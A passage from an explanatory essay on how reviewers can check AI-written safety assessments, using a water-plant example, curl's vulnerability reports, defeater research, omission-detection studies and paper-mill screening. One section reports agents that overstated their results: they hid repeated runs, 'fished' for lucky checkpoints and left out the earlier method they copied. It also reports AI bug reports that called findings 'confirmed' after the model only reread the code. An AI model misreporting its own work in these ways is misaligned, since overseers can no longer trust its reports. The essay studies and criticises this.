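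The two students needed about 10 hours for their sample, or roughly five minutes a claim. At that pace, a report with 500 claims would take more than 40 hours, so few organisations will check every claim by hand. A reasonable compromise is to have software find the passage and a person grade it. The software should copy the passage word for word and give the page, so the person can read the surrounding text.

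### When the AI ran the tests itself

Some assessments report tests that a model carried out. Suppose an agent (a model that can run programs) tests the water plant's firewall and writes that all 40 attempts to get through it failed. The evidence is the log of what the agent did, the code it ran and the raw output. The summary is a set of claims about that evidence, and a reviewer can grade them the same way as claims about a published report.

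*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI, which gave 3,000 hours of processor time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 and asked them to invent a better way to train a language model. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. It also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the paper in training.

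| Model | In the write-up | In the measurements and transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | A detailed account of its mechanism and no mention of repeated runs | 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, 15% after adjustment |
| Claude Fable 5 | An improvement, with repeated runs mentioned in passing and only for some measures | No improvement |
| GPT-6 Astra | No mention of SDPO or of any earlier method behind its own | The highest score of the four, from a partial copy of SDPO |
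| Claude Fable 5.1 | One change presented as the main novelty | The change contributed little to the score |

The adjustment for Sol accounts for its method slowing down training, and excludes what it gained by repeating runs. Sol and Fable 5 had both run nearly identical training several times, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck. If such a method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, a single run will be right on average, but the best of ten will be about 1.5 points too high on average. The transcripts show that both models had recognised this, and Fable 5 described its extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

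Owen and Bye don't claim to know whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. They also tested a few models on a single task, so their results don't show how often agents overstate their work. But they note that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue". A reviewer who checked each sentence of such a write-up against the log might find support for nearly all of them. The reviewer would find the missing runs only by also checking whether each run in the log appears in the write-up.

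For the firewall test, a reviewer could work through the records in this order:

1. Count the attempts in the log. If there are 55 and the summary reports 40, someone has to explain the other 15.
2. Recalculate the main result from the raw output.
3. Read the part of the code that decides what counts as a failed attempt. If it counts every lost connection as a success for the firewall, the firewall would pass even when the network cable was unplugged.
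4. Repeat a few attempts on the real equipment, chosen by the reviewer.

The log has to come from the computer system that ran the agent, because a log the agent wrote afterwards is only more generated text. Another model's opinion of the write-up is a weak substitute for these records. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) warns that an automated reviewer of AI-run research "cannot be trusted in isolation".

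### Vulnerability reports and the curl project

Software security allows an unusually direct test of a claim. Someone who reports a flaw can include a reproducer, a script that triggers the flaw so the maintainers can see it. Stenberg, whose team maintains curl, asks for one with every report because otherwise his team has to build it. Curl has about 30 billion installations, and he has regularly published accounts of how the reports he receives turn out.

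In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg wrote that about 20% of the vulnerability reports submitted that year were "AI slop" and that only about 5% had proved to be genuine vulnerabilities. Each report occupied three or four people, usually for half an hour each but sometimes for up to three hours. At those rates, the team spent between 30 and 240 person-hours for every real vulnerability.

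Asking people whether they had used AI did not help much. According to LWN, a news site that covers open-source software, Stenberg added the question to the submission form, but people stopped admitting to AI use after three or four reports. Honest answers would have been a poor guide anyway. In his *Daniel's week* email of 13 December 2025, Stenberg counted two of six new reports as obvious slop, but AI tools had also found all three vulnerabilities the project was then waiting to announce.

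The project stopped paying for reports at the start of February 2026. By April, Stenberg no longer considered slop a problem (*High-Quality Chaos*, 2026). Almost every report now involved AI, and reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, but 15% to 16% were confirmed vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as in 2024, before the slop began. The improvement came soon after the project ended payments and changed its reporting platform, and AI models were also getting better, so his figures can't show which change mattered most.

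The reports still overstated their findings. In May, curl received a report of a scan of its code by Anthropic's model Claude Mythos. The report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), Stenberg wrote that his team spent hours on the five and accepted one, of low severity. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation explains, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. The report's note on methods described the check on each finding as "direct source inspection", so "confirmed" meant that the model had read the code again.

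In September, by contrast, Anthropic sent curl a report on the upload flaw from the water-plant example, with a complete demonstration that the maintainers could run. They confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. It was one of curl's worst flaws in years, and AI presumably helped find it.

The largest set of reports arrived on 5 November, when Anthropic's scanning service sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities, with reproducers, to curl. Stenberg gives his team's verdicts in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, and they fit the four grades closely.

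| Grade | The curl team's verdict | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | A vulnerability | 5 |
| Partly supported | A real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Unsupported | Not a bug | 3 |
| Contradicted | The reverse of the truth | 1 |

Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) were right that something in the code needed fixing, but only 5 (11%) were right that the code had a security vulnerability. The repair suggested in one report would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

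A reproducer shows whether the program behaves as described, but someone still has to judge whether that behaviour endangers anyone. Most of the November disagreements were about that judgement. Stenberg complains that models find sequences of options that no real application would use and classify the result as a security problem. His team had also recently raised its threshold for calling a bug a vulnerability, so some of the 36 bugs might have qualified earlier in the year.

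### A number with no source

Engineers can rarely demonstrate a hazard so easily, and nobody can run a reproducer for an accident expected once in 10,000 nights. They estimate its likelihood instead, but a model can write "the likelihood of an overdose is 1 in 10,000" without estimating anything. If the sentence has no citation, a program that compares claims with their sources won't check it.

A reviewer can start by calculating what the figure implies over a year. If it means 1 in 10,000 per night, the chance of an overdose at the plant in a year is about 3.6%, or 1 in 28. If it means 1 in 10,000 per year, the chance is several hundred times lower.

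The figure can't have come from the bench test in Test Report 14 alone, because 200 successes in a row show only that the failure rate is probably below 1.5%. To show with the same confidence (95%) that it is below 1 in 10,000, the manufacturer would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

The writer could have reached this figure by multiplying two failure rates. If the controller tries to add too much chlorine on one night in 150, and the cut-off fails one time in 67, an overdose would be expected on about one night in 10,000. This estimate would be grounded if records supported both rates and the two failures were independent. But a sensor covered in scale could cause both failures at once, and the true likelihood would then be much higher.

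Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz, who studied how governments use scientific advice, devised a notation called NUSAP to make such gaps visible. Their book *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy* (1990) explains the notation, whose letters stand for five things that should accompany a number.

| Part | Meaning | In the plant's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Numeral | The number itself | 1 in 10,000 |
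| Unit | What the number counts | Missing: per night or per year? |
| Spread | The range in which the true value may lie | Missing |
| Assessment | How reliable the writer judges the number to be | Missing |
| Pedigree | How somebody produced the number | Missing |

Pedigree is the most useful part for finding ungrounded figures. Reviewers score it from 0 to 4 on several criteria that vary by subject. Suppose the council asks where the figure came from, and the writer points to a handbook that gives the nightly failure rate of dosing pumps as 1 in 10,000.

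| Criterion | A score of 4 | A score of 0 | The handbook figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | Measures exactly the right thing | Has no clear relation to it | 1, because a pump failure is seldom an overdose |
| Empirical basis | Many direct measurements | A crude guess | 3, from records of a few plants |
| Method | Best available practice | No visible method | 2, because experts disagree about the method |
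| Validation | Compared with independent measurements | Never compared with anything | 0 |

The total is 6 out of 16, but the separate scores are more informative. The handbook has decent evidence about pumps, but the assessment cites it for a claim about overdoses. An average would partly hide this mismatch. If the writer could not say where the figure came from, the figure would score 0 on every line, and the council should treat the likelihood as unknown.

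Pedigree scores are judgements, so two competent reviewers may give the same handbook different scores, such as 2 and 3. It helps if they score separately and then discuss the differences. Reviewers also shouldn't accept a pedigree table just because the assessment includes one, since a model can generate the scores as easily as the original figure. Any score above 0 should come with the record that justifies it, such as the handbook page or the list of plants.

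## Does the argument hold, and what does it leave out?

An assessment can cite real sources, report them all accurately and still reach a conclusion that does not follow from them. To find such a fault, a reviewer has to check how the writer combined the claims. The reviewer also has to look for hazards the writer left out.

### How a safety argument is laid out

Engineers often draw a safety argument as a diagram so that reviewers don't have to search hundreds of pages for it. Yu and colleagues describe the most common notation, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A rectangle contains a claim, a parallelogram contains the reasoning that splits it into sub-claims, and a circle contains evidence. Other symbols show context and assumptions, and a hollow diamond marks a claim that nobody has supported yet.

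Suppose the water plant's manager hears that untreated water would reach the town if the cut-off stopped the pump overnight. The manager asks a model to deal with the objection, and the model adds this argument to the assessment:

| Part | Statement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | If the cut-off stops the pump at night, the town still gets disinfected water | The three sub-claims |
| Context | Nobody is on site from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., and one engineer is on call | Staff rota |
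| Reasoning | The engineer arrives before the stored water runs out | None needed beyond the sub-claims |
| Sub-claim | An alarm reaches the engineer within a minute | Log of 60 test alarms, the slowest taking 40 seconds |
| Sub-claim | The engineer arrives within an hour | Records of 30 night call-outs, the slowest taking 52 minutes |
| Sub-claim | The storage tank holds three hours' supply | Tank survey and flow-meter readings |

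All the records exist and the model has reported them correctly, so each sub-claim would be graded "supported". The arithmetic also works, with about two hours to spare.

The GSN standard uses a four-step review that Tim Kelly, a safety researcher, proposed in 2007. Reviewers identify the argument, check that the diagram follows the rules of the notation, check that the argument contains enough detail to judge, and then try to defeat it. The plant's argument passes the first three steps but fails the last.

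### Adding "unless"

One way to look for defeaters is to add "unless" to each claim. Gohar and Lutz (2024), in *CoDefeater*, give the example of a small drone that has enough battery charge for its mission, unless its battery monitor is inaccurate. The plant's three sub-claims each have a defeater of this kind:

- The alarm reaches the engineer within a minute, unless the cut-off doesn't set it off. Staff triggered all 60 test alarms by unplugging the pump. When the cut-off stops the pump, the controller records a normal stop and sends no alarm.
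- The engineer arrives within an hour, unless arriving isn't enough. The cut-off acted because the sensor showed too much chlorine, so the engineer has to find out whether the sensor or the dose is wrong before restarting the pump.
- The tank holds three hours' supply, unless untreated water gets into it. The tank keeps filling after the pump stops. If the water mixes evenly and the tank stays full, then after 53 minutes about a quarter of the water leaving it has had no chlorine added.

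These are undercutting defeaters, which break the link between the evidence and the conclusion without disputing the evidence. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false. For example, the plant's records might show that the cut-off stopped the pump one night in June and the morning shift found almost no chlorine in the town's tap water. That would refute the main claim without revealing which step had failed.

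Adding sources for the three sub-claims would not resolve any of these objections. The plant could either connect the cut-off to the alarm or shut the tank's inlet whenever the pump stops, and then test the whole sequence one night.

### What the NASA survey found

A model can produce an argument like this one, or a list of objections to it, in seconds. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) looked for evidence that models do either job well. They found 14 works on the subject. Seven proposed using models to write arguments, six to find defeaters and four to translate arguments into formal logic; some proposed more than one use. Only eight of the 14 works described a test of whether the proposal worked.

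In four of the works, researchers quizzed a model about the notation. One group asked, for instance, how many elements a goal structure has and whether a parent element can have several children. The answers are in manuals available online, and knowing them is only weak evidence that a model can judge an argument.

Six works checked whether a model could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had already written. Graydon and Lehman point out that the examples came from papers older than the models' training cut-offs, so the answers may have been in the training data. The examples were also small and academic, and lacked much of what aircraft certification requires. This kind of comparison also depends on the human version being right. Some researchers complained that a model had not produced the "right number" of defeaters, although nobody knows what that number is.

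Graydon and Lehman found no evidence that models have an ability that "generalizes to full safety arguments for any domain". This is a criticism of the tests and doesn't prove that models lack the ability. Newer models would probably score higher on the same quizzes, but those scores would be no better evidence of the ability.

Graydon and Lehman object to the usual reply that an engineer will check whatever the model writes. They argue that "supervision is a different task" from writing and that nobody knows how well people do it. An engineer who only reads that the plant's storage tank "holds three hours' supply" can check the survey, agree and move on, but one who writes about the tank has to work out where its water comes from during those three hours.

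They also ask what baseline a model should have to beat. Researchers tend to compare the model with an unaided person, but an organisation could give its engineers a checklist of common defeaters instead of a model. A checklist costs very little and leaves the thinking to the engineers.

### Can models find defeaters?

The best reason to use models here is that they come up with good objections. Gohar and Lutz gave GPT-3.5, which was already an old model at the time, claims from two safety arguments and asked it for defeaters. One argument covered the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams, and the other covered the drone's battery. Human analysts had listed 123 defeaters for the two arguments. The model fully matched more than half, partly matched more than a third and missed 17.

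When asked for more defeaters for the drone, the model produced five that the analysts had missed but considered feasible. One was that the drone might have to keep dodging birds, which do sometimes attack drones. The model also suggested some far-fetched defeaters, such as budget constraints.

The collider argument is open to Graydon and Lehman's objection that the model may have seen it in training. The drone argument mostly isn't, because the researchers had recently written it themselves, but it has only six claims.

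The 17 misses are more useful to a reviewer than the matches. Many of them are doubts about an assumption behind the claim. One claim about the collider depended on the assumption that the system should monitor a particular 10 MHz signal. The analysts raised the possibility that the system might mistake a similar signal for that one, which the model missed. The defeater about the plant's storage tank also concerns an unstated assumption, that the stored water stays treated.

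Bloomfield had a similar experience when he asked ChatGPT and Gemini for defeaters to the claims in an engineering project's report. Their lists covered much the same core risks, and each added some the other lacked. Neither contained the specific defeater he considered most important, although both included its general class.

Somebody then has to decide which defeaters deserve an answer, and experts disagree about that. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed the marks that two safety experts had given 171 model-written defeaters for the collider and a car's adaptive cruise control. The experts marked how well each defeater explained what was wrong, where and why. For the "why", one expert gave top marks to 55 of the 75 cruise-control defeaters and the other to 50, but they gave the same mark to only 42, about as many as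 chance would produce.

Rohlinger and colleagues trained a program to predict the experts' marks, and it did fairly well, with an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.84. However, it learned from defeaters the experts had agreed on, which are probably the easier ones. It also measures relevance partly by how closely a defeater's wording resembles the safety argument, which could count against an objection about something the argument never mentions.

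### AI reviews of whole safety cases

Yu and colleagues asked four models to review four published safety and security cases, producing 960 reviews. On a scale from 1 (no errors) to 5 (full of errors), the models' average ratings all fell between 2.5 and 3.75. Despite these similar averages, the models agreed with each other on individual cases about as often as chance would predict.

There is no public answer key for such reviews, so one of the researchers graded them on how informative, coherent and useful they were. Some were good. For example, DeepSeek-R1 flagged an unsupported claim in the safety case for a pain-relief pump that overinfusion (delivering too much of the drug) had been dealt with. Other reviews referred to parts of the diagram that did not exist, or left out some of the duplicate labels the model had been told to list. These were 2024 and 2025 models, and newer ones may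 invent less. An engineer can still use this kind of review to find places to check, but not to decide whether the safety case is sound.

DeepSeek-R1 could spot the missing evidence because the safety case diagram included a claim about overinfusion with no support beneath it. If the pump's designers had never thought of overinfusion, the diagram would not have shown a gap.

### What experts accepted in AI-written hazard analyses

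Engineers carry out a hazard analysis to identify hazards such as overinfusion before they write the safety argument. In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025) tested Claude Opus 4.1 on one part of this work for nuclear power, predicting how operators might fail during an accident. The model wrote two scenarios in which a steam generator tube bursts, then analysed the operators' possible failures with IDHEAS-ECA, a method from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Two experts in the method reviewed the analysis.

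The experts said the six operator failures the AI listed were "not incorrect". Hildebrandt and Arigi also thought the scenarios were technically coherent, with realistic alarms and timings, although two of the pressure settings may have come from different plant designs. The experts objected mostly to the method.

| What the model wrote | The experts' objection |
|---|---|
| It began with a list of operator failures | The method first requires a narrative of events, a timeline and a task analysis |
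| It treated cooling the reactor and lowering its pressure as separate failures | Analysts usually model them as one, because each action affects the other |
| It counted warning signs from before the reactor shut down | Analysts normally count only the cues named in the procedures |
| It rated some working conditions as "positive" | The method has no positive rating |
| It named the "dominant failure modes" | Nobody had calculated any probabilities yet |

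The ranking of failure modes is the most serious of these faults for someone making a decision, because it gives a result without the calculation behind it. The trial was small, with one model and one type of accident, and the researchers gave the model no plant data. With the plant's procedures, the model might have done better on the details, but the steps it missed were part of the method it had been told to use.

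Chemical plants often use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team goes through the plant part by part and applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to each flow. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* tested four models on this task. All four produced worksheets that scored above 86% for similarity to a reference, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were semantically valid. A scenario can evidently contain the expected vocabulary without making sense. The models also relied heavily on procedures as safeguards, and those safeguards may not exist at a plant with no staff on site to follow the procedures.

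Other trials have had mixed results too. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) summarises several, including one in which 64% of a model's responses contained something useful and another in which about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 listed needed correction. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) found weaknesses in stand-alone analyses by ChatGPT and Gemini. *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models* (Seldon, 2025) compared models' functional-safety documents with those of experienced engineers and concluded that models help with documentation and traceability but don't replace the engineers. *AI-assisted HAZOP* (Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025), in which experts reviewed a model's analysis of a portable water production system, likewise presents the model as an aid to the early stages of the work.

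By far the largest test is *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, September 2026), which collected 3,000 hazard analyses that certified engineers had written for real car projects. All concern the same malfunction, unintended drive force, but the road, weather, speed and other traffic vary. Nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, had to describe what could happen in 1,000 of these situations and then rate the risk.

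When given a few examples, the models scored between 0.96 and 1.00 out of 1 at naming who was in danger. Wu and colleagues describe the models' hazard narratives as often plausible, but no model scored above 0.20 on their measure of whether the chain of events matched the engineers' version. The models often left out the details that made the situation dangerous.

The models did worse at rating risk. Under the car industry's safety standard, engineers rate how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises, and whether the people involved could control it. A table converts the three ratings into a safety level. The best model's average F1 score across the levels was 0.261, where 1 is perfect. Judging whether people could control the situation was especially hard.

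Asking the models to write out their reasoning first made one dangerous error more common. Of the situations to which the engineers had assigned a safety level, the models put 41.0% in the lowest category, which requires no special safety measures, compared with 14.9% without this step. A reader might have found those answers more convincing because each came with an explanation.

### Why omissions are hard to detect

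The most detailed evidence on omissions comes from medicine, where AI "scribes" draft the doctor's note from the audio of a consultation. In three published audits, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the scribes' errors. Companies usually check the notes with a "judge", a second model that reads the transcript and the note and flags problems. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges detect omissions. Fox works for Composo, a company whose judge was among those tested.

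They could not use existing doctors' notes as an answer key, because all 98 they examined differed materially from the transcripts. Instead, they listed the facts in each transcript, corrected its note until it contained them, and then made copies with one error each. The main test used 293 copies with a fact removed, 202 with a statement added or altered, and 112 clean notes.

The main measure, paired discrimination, is the chance that a judge rates the flawed copy below the matching clean copy, with ties counted as half. Guessing would give 0.5. Eight versions of an ordinary judge achieved 0.79 to 0.94 when statements had been added or altered, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when something had been omitted.

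AbsenceBench, an earlier test by Fu and colleagues (2025), suggests a reason. According to Fox and colleagues, it showed models an original document beside an edited one. The models found insertions with F1 scores of 86% to 99.5%, but their scores dropped by an average of 56.9% on deletions. A language model attends to pieces of the text it is given, and a deleted passage leaves no piece to attend to. Models did much better when the researchers put a marker wherever they had deleted something, but a reviewer can't add such markers without knowing what is missing.

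Fox and colleagues tried to improve the detection of omissions by telling the judge to check for missing information, asking for a score instead of a yes or no, and combining eight answers instead of using one. Together, these changes raised paired discrimination on omissions from 0.50 to only 0.63. Explicitly telling Composo's judge to report omissions nearly doubled the share it caught, to 25.6%, but it also flagged 12.1% of clean notes. An automatic search for better prompt wording improved the best ordinary judge by 0.004 on notes it had not seen. Giving a judge more time to reason somewhat improved its detection of omissions, but also of added and altered statements, so the gap between them remained.

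### Listing first, then checking

The remedy that partly worked was to check the note for specific facts instead of asking whether anything was missing. One model reads only the transcript and lists the medically important facts, about 38 per consultation. A second step removes weak entries and grades the rest by severity. A model then checks whether each fact is in the note, and the system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

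Fox and colleagues also got good results by using a single long prompt to have a model make the list and check it in one go. The automatic search had produced this prompt earlier, but the prompt worked only once the model had enough room to carry out the instructions.

| Method | Paired score, omissions | Paired score, added or altered | Flawed notes flagged (omissions) | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
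| Best ordinary judge | 0.63 | 0.94 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Ordinary judge answering yes or no | 0.59 | 0.87 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Separate list, then a check of each fact | 0.80 | 0.66 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that lists and checks | 0.67 | 0.98 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, they got only about a third of the improvement. Most of it came from asking a separate question about each fact.

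Averaging the answers lost much of the benefit. One missing fact out of 38 barely changes an average, and coverage averaged 95.3% for complete notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission. On one set of notes, flagging any absent critical fact caught 20.6% of the omissions, while a cut-off on the average caught 7.6% with the same number of false alarms.

Even the better method missed nearly two thirds of the omissions. The separate list caught none of the 57 cases where the missing fact still appeared elsewhere in the note, for instance when an examination finding was gone from its own section but the diagnosis mentioned it. It was also weaker than an ordinary judge at spotting added or altered statements, so a reviewer needs both kinds of check.

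The false alarm rates came from notes that the researchers had made complete. On real notes from commercial scribes, the separate list flagged 51.7% of notes with a confirmed omission, but also 22.4% of notes that a panel had cleared. Its flags were still informative, since it named the fact the panel had found missing in 34 of the 45 flagged notes with a confirmed omission.

### An independent list of hazards

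Before reading a safety assessment, a reviewer can apply the same idea by listing the hazards it should cover. Siddique argues that the order matters, because an engineer who starts from an AI draft tends to think within its categories and spend most of the time checking what the draft already contains. He calls this narrowing the "competence shadow".

Reading a model's draft first could make an engineer miss hazards they would have found alone. Suppose, for illustration, that a model finds half of a plant's hazards and an engineer working alone finds 70% of any set of them. If the two work separately and combine their lists, they find 85%. If the engineer reads the draft first and then finds only 40% of what the model missed, the total is 70%, no better than the engineer alone. Siddique's paper is theoretical and doesn't measure the size of the effect, but working separately takes little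 enough extra effort to be worth doing anyway.

For hazards, the procedure could go like this:

1. Somebody who has not seen the draft lists the hazards, using a description of the system, conversations with the people who run it, incident records and checklists for similar systems.
2. The same person marks each hazard as critical if leaving it out could change the decision. Doing this before reading the draft prevents the draft from influencing the choice.
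3. A reviewer looks for the passage that deals with each hazard and records the page, or writes "absent". The passage has to give a cause, a consequence and a safeguard, because a mention in a glossary or an appendix protects nobody.
4. If a critical hazard is absent, the assessment goes back to its writer, whatever share of the list it covers.
5. The reviewer adds any hazards that appear only in the draft, and can then ask a model to suggest more.

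*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes a useful exercise for the first step. The person spends 90 minutes, without automated help, applying guidewords such as "no", "partial", "deferred" and "assumed" to the system and writing down defeaters that nobody has recorded. At the water plant, "no" brings up the case where there is no chlorine, and "assumed" might bring up the assumption that stored water stays treated.

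Here is part of a list for the plant, compared with the original two-paragraph assessment.

| Hazard on the independent list | Critical for unstaffed nights? | In the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Too much chlorine in the water | Yes | Paragraph on the cut-off |
| An outsider changes the dose | Yes | Paragraph on the firewall |
| No chlorine after the pump stops | Yes | Absent |
| A worker falls from the tank ladder | No, because nobody is there | Absent |

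The assessment covers half of this list, but the percentage doesn't matter because omitting the ladder is harmless, while omitting chlorine is enough to send the assessment back. For a long document, software could do much of the searching in step 3, provided that a person confirms each "absent" result. The detection rates from clinical notes are not a reliable guide to the rates for safety assessments, since they changed greatly even between the test notes and real ones.

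### Hazards on nobody's list

In the clinical study, the transcript contained every fact the note could be expected to include. When the researchers tested their listing method on consultations they had written themselves, it recovered 646 of 650 known facts. There is no comparable record of everything that can go wrong at a water plant, so this procedure will miss any hazard that is absent from both the independent list and the draft.

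Incident records can't fill all the gaps. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) notes that voluntary aviation reports are skewed towards events that somebody noticed and survived, so they under-represent catastrophic hazards. A list built from such reports would be weakest on those hazards, which matter most.

Bloomfield tried a method that biologists use to count fish. They catch and tag some fish, release them, and see how many tagged ones turn up in a second catch. For two lists of hazards, the estimated total is

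*N* = (*n*₁ × *n*₂) / *m*

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the lists and *m* is the number of hazards on both. Suppose the reviewer lists 12 hazards, the draft has 15, and 9 are on both. The estimate is 12 × 15 / 9 = 20. The two lists together contain 18 different hazards, so about two are probably missing from both.

The formula assumes that the lists are independent. Bloomfield called his estimate of about 70 defeaters speculative and "not meaningful", partly because the two models had learned from similar texts. Shared sources make the lists look more complete than they are. If the reviewer and the model had used the same handbook, 11 hazards might be on both lists. The estimate would then be about 16, the number already listed, and the reviewer would wrongly conclude that nothing was missing.

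## Can the methods that expose paper mills be used here?

The checks so far examine one assessment at a time, and a careful fake can pass many of them. Investigators of paper mills, which mass-produce fake or worthless research papers for sale, have the same problem with single papers, so they compare thousands of them and look for traces of how the papers were made.

### Tortured phrases

Some mills run published text through paraphrasing software to evade plagiarism checkers. The software replaces words with synonyms, even in technical terms, so "glucose intolerance" becomes "glucose bigotry" and "random forest", a statistical method, becomes "arbitrary timberland". In *Tortured phrases*, Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021) reported a number of these, mainly in computer science. They looked closely at one affected journal, *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, and found that it had suddenly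 begun accepting many more articles and spending much less time assessing them.

Cabanac's Problematic Paper Screener now searches the literature daily for about 4,000 tortured phrases (Swart and Cabanac, *Year after year*, 2024). By early 2025 it had found them in 18,582 documents (*Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences*, 2025). A person has to check each flag. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025), an article about tortured phrases, predicts that the screener will flag it because it quotes so many of them.

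A mill can avoid leaving this trace by paraphrasing with a language model, which will normally leave "random forest" alone.

### Templates

Mills probably also save time by filling in templates, changing the gene, the tumour and the drug from one paper to the next. Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, trained BERT, a small, older language model, to recognise such papers from their titles and abstracts. They used 2,202 cancer papers that journals had retracted as suspected mill products and 2,202 presumably genuine ones. They trained the model on most of these and tested it on the rest and on a separate set of papers that experts in image manipulation had listed as suspect.

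| Test papers | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Retracted papers and controls | 87% (239 of 276) | 4% (12 of 275) |
| Papers that image experts suspected, and controls | 87% (2,698 of 3,094) | 0.9% (27 of 3,100) |

The program then flagged 9.87% of 2.6 million cancer papers published between 1999 and 2024. The share rose from about 1% of each year's papers in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s.

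Scancar and colleagues calculate that if a tenth of cancer papers come from mills and the false positive rate is 4%, about 30% of the flags are wrong. If the false positive rate is 0.9% instead, about 8% are wrong. But if mills produce 3% of papers, an earlier estimate for biomedicine as a whole, and the false positive rate is 4%, about 60% of the flags are wrong. The control papers came mostly from four leading journals, Nordic institutions and highly cited Taiwanese research, so the program could wrongly flag ordinary honest papers more often than either test suggests.

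Some evidence suggests that the detector picks up more than a writing style. Using only titles and abstracts, it flagged 72% of 873 papers in which other researchers had found wrong or unverifiable genetic sequences or cell lines.

A mill can evade the program by writing new templates. The number of flagged papers stopped rising after 2022, and Scancar and colleagues list a switch to new, AI-written templates as one possible reason. Three journals are trying the program on new submissions. Their editors never reject a paper on a flag alone, and they don't tell authors about flags, so that mills can't learn which wording to change.

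### Reused images and data

Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*, studied 2,213 papers that shared images with one another, according to comments on PubPeer, a website where readers discuss published papers. The papers formed clusters, and those in nearly every cluster were published within a short period by a few publishers, as one would expect if a mill used one bank of images for each batch. Journals had retracted only 34.1% of the papers. Image generators will make this trace easier to avoid, because a mill can produce a new image for each paper.

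Other formulaic papers use real data. NHANES, a public survey of Americans' health and nutrition, covers more than 700 variables, and software can extract and analyse them automatically. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) found 341 papers that each linked a single factor in NHANES to a health condition. About four appeared each year between 2014 and 2021, but 190 appeared between January and early October 2024. The recognisable sign is that these papers repeat the same method with different variables.

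The recipe produces false findings because it offers so many chances to find something. If none of 700 variables had any connection with depression, testing each at the usual 5% threshold would still produce about 35 "significant" links. Suchak and colleagues took 28 papers that each reported a link with depression and corrected their *p*-values (a *p*-value is the chance of a result at least that strong if there is no real link). With *N* results, the one with the *k*th smallest *p*-value becomes

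corrected *p* = *p* × (*N*/*k*) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*)

The link with muscle mass had a *p*-value of 0.008 and tied for 14th and 15th place, so its corrected value is 0.008 × 28/15 × 3.93 = 0.059, just over the threshold. Only 13 of the 28 links remained significant after the correction.

Many of the papers also used only part of the data. Of 14 papers on one measure of inflammation, ten left out years that were available. Two of them linked the measure to diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although the survey had diabetes data from 1999 to 2020. Choosing the years after seeing the results gives a researcher still more chances to find a publishable link.

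Suchak and colleagues did not show that paper mills had written these papers, and honest researchers can also follow a flawed template. Anyone trying to avoid detection can switch to another public dataset or add a few variables. It is harder to find an innocent explanation for repetition. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* found 411 NHANES papers that studied the same factor and outcome as at least one other paper, and three of these factor-outcome pairs had six papers each.

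### Networks of people

Mills also need somebody to accept their papers. Richardson and colleagues looked for editors at the journal PLOS ONE who had accepted retracted or publicly criticised papers more often than chance would explain, and for editors whose own papers were repeatedly handled by that group. They identified 45 editors (0.25% of the total) who had handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30.2% of those it later retracted. More than half of the 45 had also written papers that the journal retracted.

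Paper mills usually escape detection by moving to other journals. Richardson and colleagues followed a business called ARDA, which offered guaranteed publication in a list of journals. When the database Scopus dropped a group of journals from its index, ARDA removed them from its list and added others. Some papers in these journals were out of place, like the walruses in the Gulf of Mexico spill plans. For example, a journal on HIV and AIDS care published an article about roasting hazelnuts.

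### What carries over to safety assessments

| Trace of a paper mill | Counterpart in safety assessments | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Tortured phrases | Garbled technical terms | Current models leave few of them |
| Template text | Findings that don't change from one system to the next | Few readers have several assessments to compare |
| Reused images | The same photograph or test log for two sites | The reader needs both documents |
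| Selected data | A few months of records from a site that has years of them | The reader has to find out what records exist |
| Networks | Failures that cluster around one assessor | Serious failures are rare, so clusters take years to show |

The check for selected data is the most useful one for somebody who has only one assessment. The water plant's manager relied on 30 night call-outs, and the slowest arrival took 52 minutes. If the plant's records go back six years and all 30 call-outs come from last summer, the council should ask how long the engineer takes to arrive in snow.

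### The substitution test

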